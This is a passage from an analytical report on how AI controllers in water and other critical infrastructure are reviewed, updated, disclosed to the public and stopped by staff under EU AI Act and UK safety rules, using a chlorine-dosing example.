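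For a system that adjusts pumps every few minutes, the best design is probably a separate safety case and rights assessment with a shared list of settings, plus fixed constraints for the most serious risks to rights. The rights assessors could then stop the project without persuading the engineers that inequality is a hazard, and the engineers would have exact limits to build into the system. This would cost more than a safety case alone, but the waterworks could keep the cost down by using the same pressure records, trial and complaint tests as evidence in both documents.

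## Who should check the argument, and when must it be reopened?

An offshore operator in Britain has to wait for the regulator to accept its safety case, and needs acceptance again before a major change. A company that sells an AI controller to an EU waterworks will instead check its own compliance with the AI Act, and may be able to retrain its model without a new assessment if it planned the retraining in advance.

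### Four reviewers

| Reviewer | What it sees | Can it stop the system beforehand? | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, for an offshore installation | The whole safety case and, if it sends inspectors, the installation | Yes, by refusing to accept the case | Specialist inspectors who know the industry |
| An assessment body, for a significant change on a main-line railway | The company's risk assessment and the evidence for it | No, the company makes the final decision | Must be competent in the field |
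| The provider, for infrastructure AI under the AI Act | Everything about its model, but often little about the plant | Only by declining to sell its own product | Knows the model best |
| The market surveillance authority, for a FRIA | The deployer's completed template | No | Must have staff who understand AI, safety and fundamental rights |

Suppose the railway wants to install its camera model at the level crossing. Under the common safety method, an assessment body examines how the company found the hazards and whether the evidence supports its risk estimate. The body must be independent of the project, although it may be a department of the same company. If the body reports that the company has tested too little in fog, the company can still go ahead, provided it records why it disagrees. If the change also needs official authorisation, however, the authority could refuse it.

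ORR's *A Guide to ROGS* (2022) confirms that Britain kept this method after leaving the EU. Before issuing a certificate, ORR itself checks more broadly whether the operator's safety management system works. ORR might never see the camera's test results unless it chose to inspect them.

The AI Act calls the provider's self-check "internal control". The provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring plan match those documents. It then signs a declaration of conformity. The compliance company The Art of Service explains that infrastructure AI goes through this process without a notified body (an officially approved outside assessor).

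The provider knows little about the plant, so an outside reviewer would need to see more than the provider's documents. If the provider's review of a chlorine controller missed 20 serious flaws, and 15 of them concerned the plant, a second reviewer who read only the provider's documents could find at most five.

The European Commission could require outside assessment without a new law. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association, the Commission can extend third-party assessment to other critical areas when providers have not applied harmonised standards or common specifications. The Commission would first need qualified assessors. The list of specialisms for notified bodies that the European Union adopted in July 2026 covers regulated products and biometrics but not water or electricity.

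An outside reviewer also has to do the work. On the Nimrod, the independent adviser QinetiQ supported the safety case without properly checking it.

A FRIA gets even less scrutiny in advance. Under Article 27, as published on the AI Act Service Desk, the deployer only has to send the market surveillance authority a completed template, and the waterworks is exempt from doing so. The authority can investigate later if it suspects a breach of the Act.

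The 2026 amendments left the notification duty, internal control for infrastructure and national registration unchanged. They made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but not of infrastructure systems. If a language-model company sold an agent to run a grid, a national authority would supervise the agent. That authority may know more about the grid than the AI Office does, but less about the model. It can ask the Act's scientific panel for help, though it may have to pay.

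### What reopens an argument?

A revision that materially changes an offshore installation's safety case takes effect only after HSE accepts it. A railway company decides for itself whether a change is significant, but it must also take into account recent changes that it judged insignificant. Learned controllers would benefit from a similar rule. If ten updates each raise the average chlorine dose by 2%, no single update looks alarming, but together they raise the dose by 22%. Reviewers should therefore compare each new version with the last fully assessed one.

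Under the AI Act, a provider must repeat its conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43* excludes changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

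A provider could use this rule responsibly by documenting that it will retrain the controller every spring, keep the same inputs, and release the new version only if it passes a fixed set of flood tests. Or it could write only that it will "retrain the model as needed" and later argue that it had planned almost any change. An authority would have to read the technical documents to know which the provider had done.

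If the waterworks made a substantial modification itself, it would become the provider and have to do the assessment. Since July 2026 the Act has specified what the original supplier must then provide, including adequate technical documents, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The supplier can avoid this duty if it has clearly ruled out changing its product into a high-risk system.

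New evidence can undermine an argument even when the system hasn't changed. The operator of a large chemical site must review its safety report when new facts or technical knowledge justify it, after a major accident, and at least every five years. Offshore operators also have a five-year limit. Five years is a long time for an AI controller on a river that can change in one season, but a scheduled review can catch slow changes that nobody has noticed.

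A FRIA has no fixed review date. The deployer must update the assessment when it "considers" that something has changed, and Article 27 does not expressly require the deployer to notify the authority again. The waterworks could set firmer triggers when it first writes its safety case. For example, it could promise to reopen the argument if the shut-off operates more than twice in a year, or if laboratory samples and the chlorine probe disagree by more than 10%.

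### Incidents and near misses

Article 73 of the AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must investigate the incident, and it must inform the authorities before altering the AI in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. The 2026 amendments created a separate reporting route for systems under the AI Office but left these rules in place for infrastructure.

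The definition of a serious incident also includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. It leaves out most near misses. If the controller sent a command that would have poisoned the water and the shut-off stopped it in time, the provider might not have to report it because nobody was hurt. Yet the safety case depends on how often this happens. The word "irreversible" also excludes many ordinary failures, such as a three-hour power cut that harms nobody.

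British accident-reporting rules are broader in this respect, since they cover certain dangerous occurrences even when they injure no one. The AI Act partly fills the gap by requiring providers to monitor how their systems perform after sale. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, three months before the duties on infrastructure AI begin.

### An update to the chlorine controller

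Suppose the waterworks has used its AI chlorine controller for two years without a dangerous failure, and the supplier offers an update. The new version has learned from floods at other plants. It also reads the water's acidity and runs on a new server. The shut-off stays the same. (All figures for this example are illustrative.)

| Claim in the original argument | Status after the update | What the waterworks has to show |
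|---|---|---|
| The engineers have found the credible hazards. | Partly lapses | What happens if the acidity probe fails or someone attacks the new server |
| The AI keeps chlorine within its limits. | Lapses | New tests on past records, floods and faulty probes, followed by a trial |
| The shut-off works, and does so independently of the AI. | The old shut-off tests still count, but the claim of independence lapses. | The new server and probe share nothing with the shut-off that could disable both |
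| Operators can take over in time. | Partly lapses | New drills, if the screens and alarms have changed or the AI now changes the dose faster |
| The most exposed customers are protected. | Partly lapses | Home dialysis patients' filters can remove the highest chlorine level the new version may produce |
| The remaining risk is tolerable and ALARP. | Lapses | A new estimate based on the other results |

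The waterworks cannot count the old version's two-year record as evidence for the new version, but it can still compare the two. If the new version proposes a dose every five minutes for 90 days while the old one stays in control, it will make 25,920 proposals. If 2% of them differ from the old version's dose by more than a tenth, the engineers can examine those 520 or so cases, starting with the ones during heavy rain. Agreement between the versions is more limited evidence, because both may use readings from the same faulty probe.

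The supplier first decides whether this update is a substantial modification. Even if it had not planned to add an acidity probe, it could argue that the controller still has the same purpose and complies with the Act. The waterworks should do its own review whatever the supplier decides. Its contract could give it the right to see the supplier's test results, refuse an update and return to the old version. Refusing is harder if the supplier stops fixing security flaws in the old version.

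### Patch now or check first?

Several large organisations had outages in quick succession in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft traced part of its November 11 outage to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. On November 17 Apple blamed an internal update for problems with its services, and the US National Security Agency lost a network it uses for classified information.

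Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, linked the NSA outage to the patching of flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. After the patches, some systems did not come back up as expected.

The US government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, although a separate breach of an unclassified CIA system was an attack. Microsoft also said AI did not cause its outage. These cases are therefore evidence about the danger of changing complex systems, not about learned controllers. In a Fortune commentary, *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) calls the absence of an attack the scary part.

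Delaying a patch is also dangerous, because once a supplier releases it, every plant that has not installed it becomes an easier target. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers use AI to reverse-engineer security patches and find the flaws they fix.

Suppose the waterworks can install a patch today, with a 2% chance of causing an outage, or test it for ten days and reduce that chance to 0.5%. If the risk of an attack through the flaw it fixes is 0.1% a day, waiting raises the risk of an attack by about 1 percentage point and lowers the risk of an outage by 1.5 points. Waiting looks better if an attack and an outage would be equally harmful. But if an attacker might poison the water, while an outage might only mean that customers use stored water for a few hours, the waterworks should probably patch at once.

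With preparation, the waterworks could instead disconnect the AI and use the old controller while engineers test the patch, or patch a spare server first and keep the original ready. If the patch doesn't change the model, the engineers can feed 10,000 stored readings to the patched system and check that it gives the same doses as before. That might take minutes, and if the doses match, the claims about the model's behaviour could stand. These steps might not catch a defect like Microsoft's, which stayed hidden for months, so the waterworks would still need a quick way to undo the patch.

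The shut-off should need urgent patches far less often, provided it has no network connection. A waterworks that connects the shut-off to the network for convenience may have to change its most important protection in a hurry.

### What may the public know?

The EU's Seveso III Directive of 2012, on major chemical hazards, requires every site it covers to tell the public what the site does, which dangerous substances it holds and how people will be warned. The largest sites must also describe their main accident scenarios and the measures to control them. People who could be affected receive safety advice at least every five years without having to ask. They can request the safety report, although the authorities may withhold parts of it for reasons such as public security. The public can also comment on a new site or a significant modification before the authorities decide.

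The AI Act requires much less disclosure to the public. Providers of infrastructure AI register only in a national database, and the Act does not require that database to be public (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 49*; European Commission, *Frequently Asked Questions*). For example, a waterworks that stores 25 tonnes of chlorine has to tell its neighbours what to do if the gas leaks, but its 200,000 customers may never learn that AI sets the chlorine dose in their water.

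There is a good argument for some secrecy, because a full safety case lists the ways a plant can fail and the devices that prevent disaster, which an attacker would want to know. But secrecy can also hide a weak argument or a known danger, as it did in the Italian waste case.

The waterworks could publish what residents need and withhold what would help attackers. It could publish the limits it promises to keep, the results for each district, the reviewer's name, the date of the last review and the fact that AI sets the dose. It could withhold the network plan, the software versions and the location of the probes. A resident who wants to object needs to know that the hill had four minutes of low pressure last week, while an attacker gains little from that figure.

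Some information, such as an unresolved weakness in the controller, is useful to both residents and attackers. An independent reviewer could read the full argument in confidence and publish a conclusion, including how many serious doubts remain and when the operator must resolve them. Residents would still have to trust the reviewer, which is easier if the reviewer can refuse approval.

### Who can stop the AI, and can staff take over?

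The AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI so that the people overseeing it can bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. A deployer must suspend the system if it has reason to believe that using it as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In Britain, a health and safety inspector can prohibit an activity that risks serious injury. At the waterworks, the night-shift operator needs the authority to stop the AI without first reaching a manager.

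A stop command must also cancel work the AI has already scheduled, as Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* argues. Suppose the pump model sends an instruction at two o'clock to switch off a pump at three. If an operator stops the model at half past two but the instruction remains in the queue, the pump will still switch off. The waterworks can check for this fault by testing the stop command while instructions are waiting.

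After the stop, the old controller or the staff have to run the plant. Manual operation can work even after a serious attack. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff went to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. This was possible because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them.

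Evidence from aviation suggests which skills fade. In a 2014 experiment, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. The study was small and waterworks operators have different jobs, but a similar pattern would be dangerous because an operator might remember how to set the dosing pump but fail to notice that the chlorine probe was wrong.

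Timed drills would show whether the staff can cope, but a strong claim needs many drills. If operators succeed in all of 20 realistic drills, the waterworks can be 95% confident only that they would succeed at least 86% of the time. Raising the 86% to 95% would take 59 successes in a row.

Regular practice need not cost much. If the waterworks ran its pumps without the AI for one day a month, it would lose about £5,000 of the £150,000 that the pump model saves each year. On some of those days, staff should also work without the AI's forecasts and suggestions, so that they practise deciding how to run the pumps as well as operating them. Practice will matter more as experienced operators retire, because their replacements may never have run the plant without the AI.
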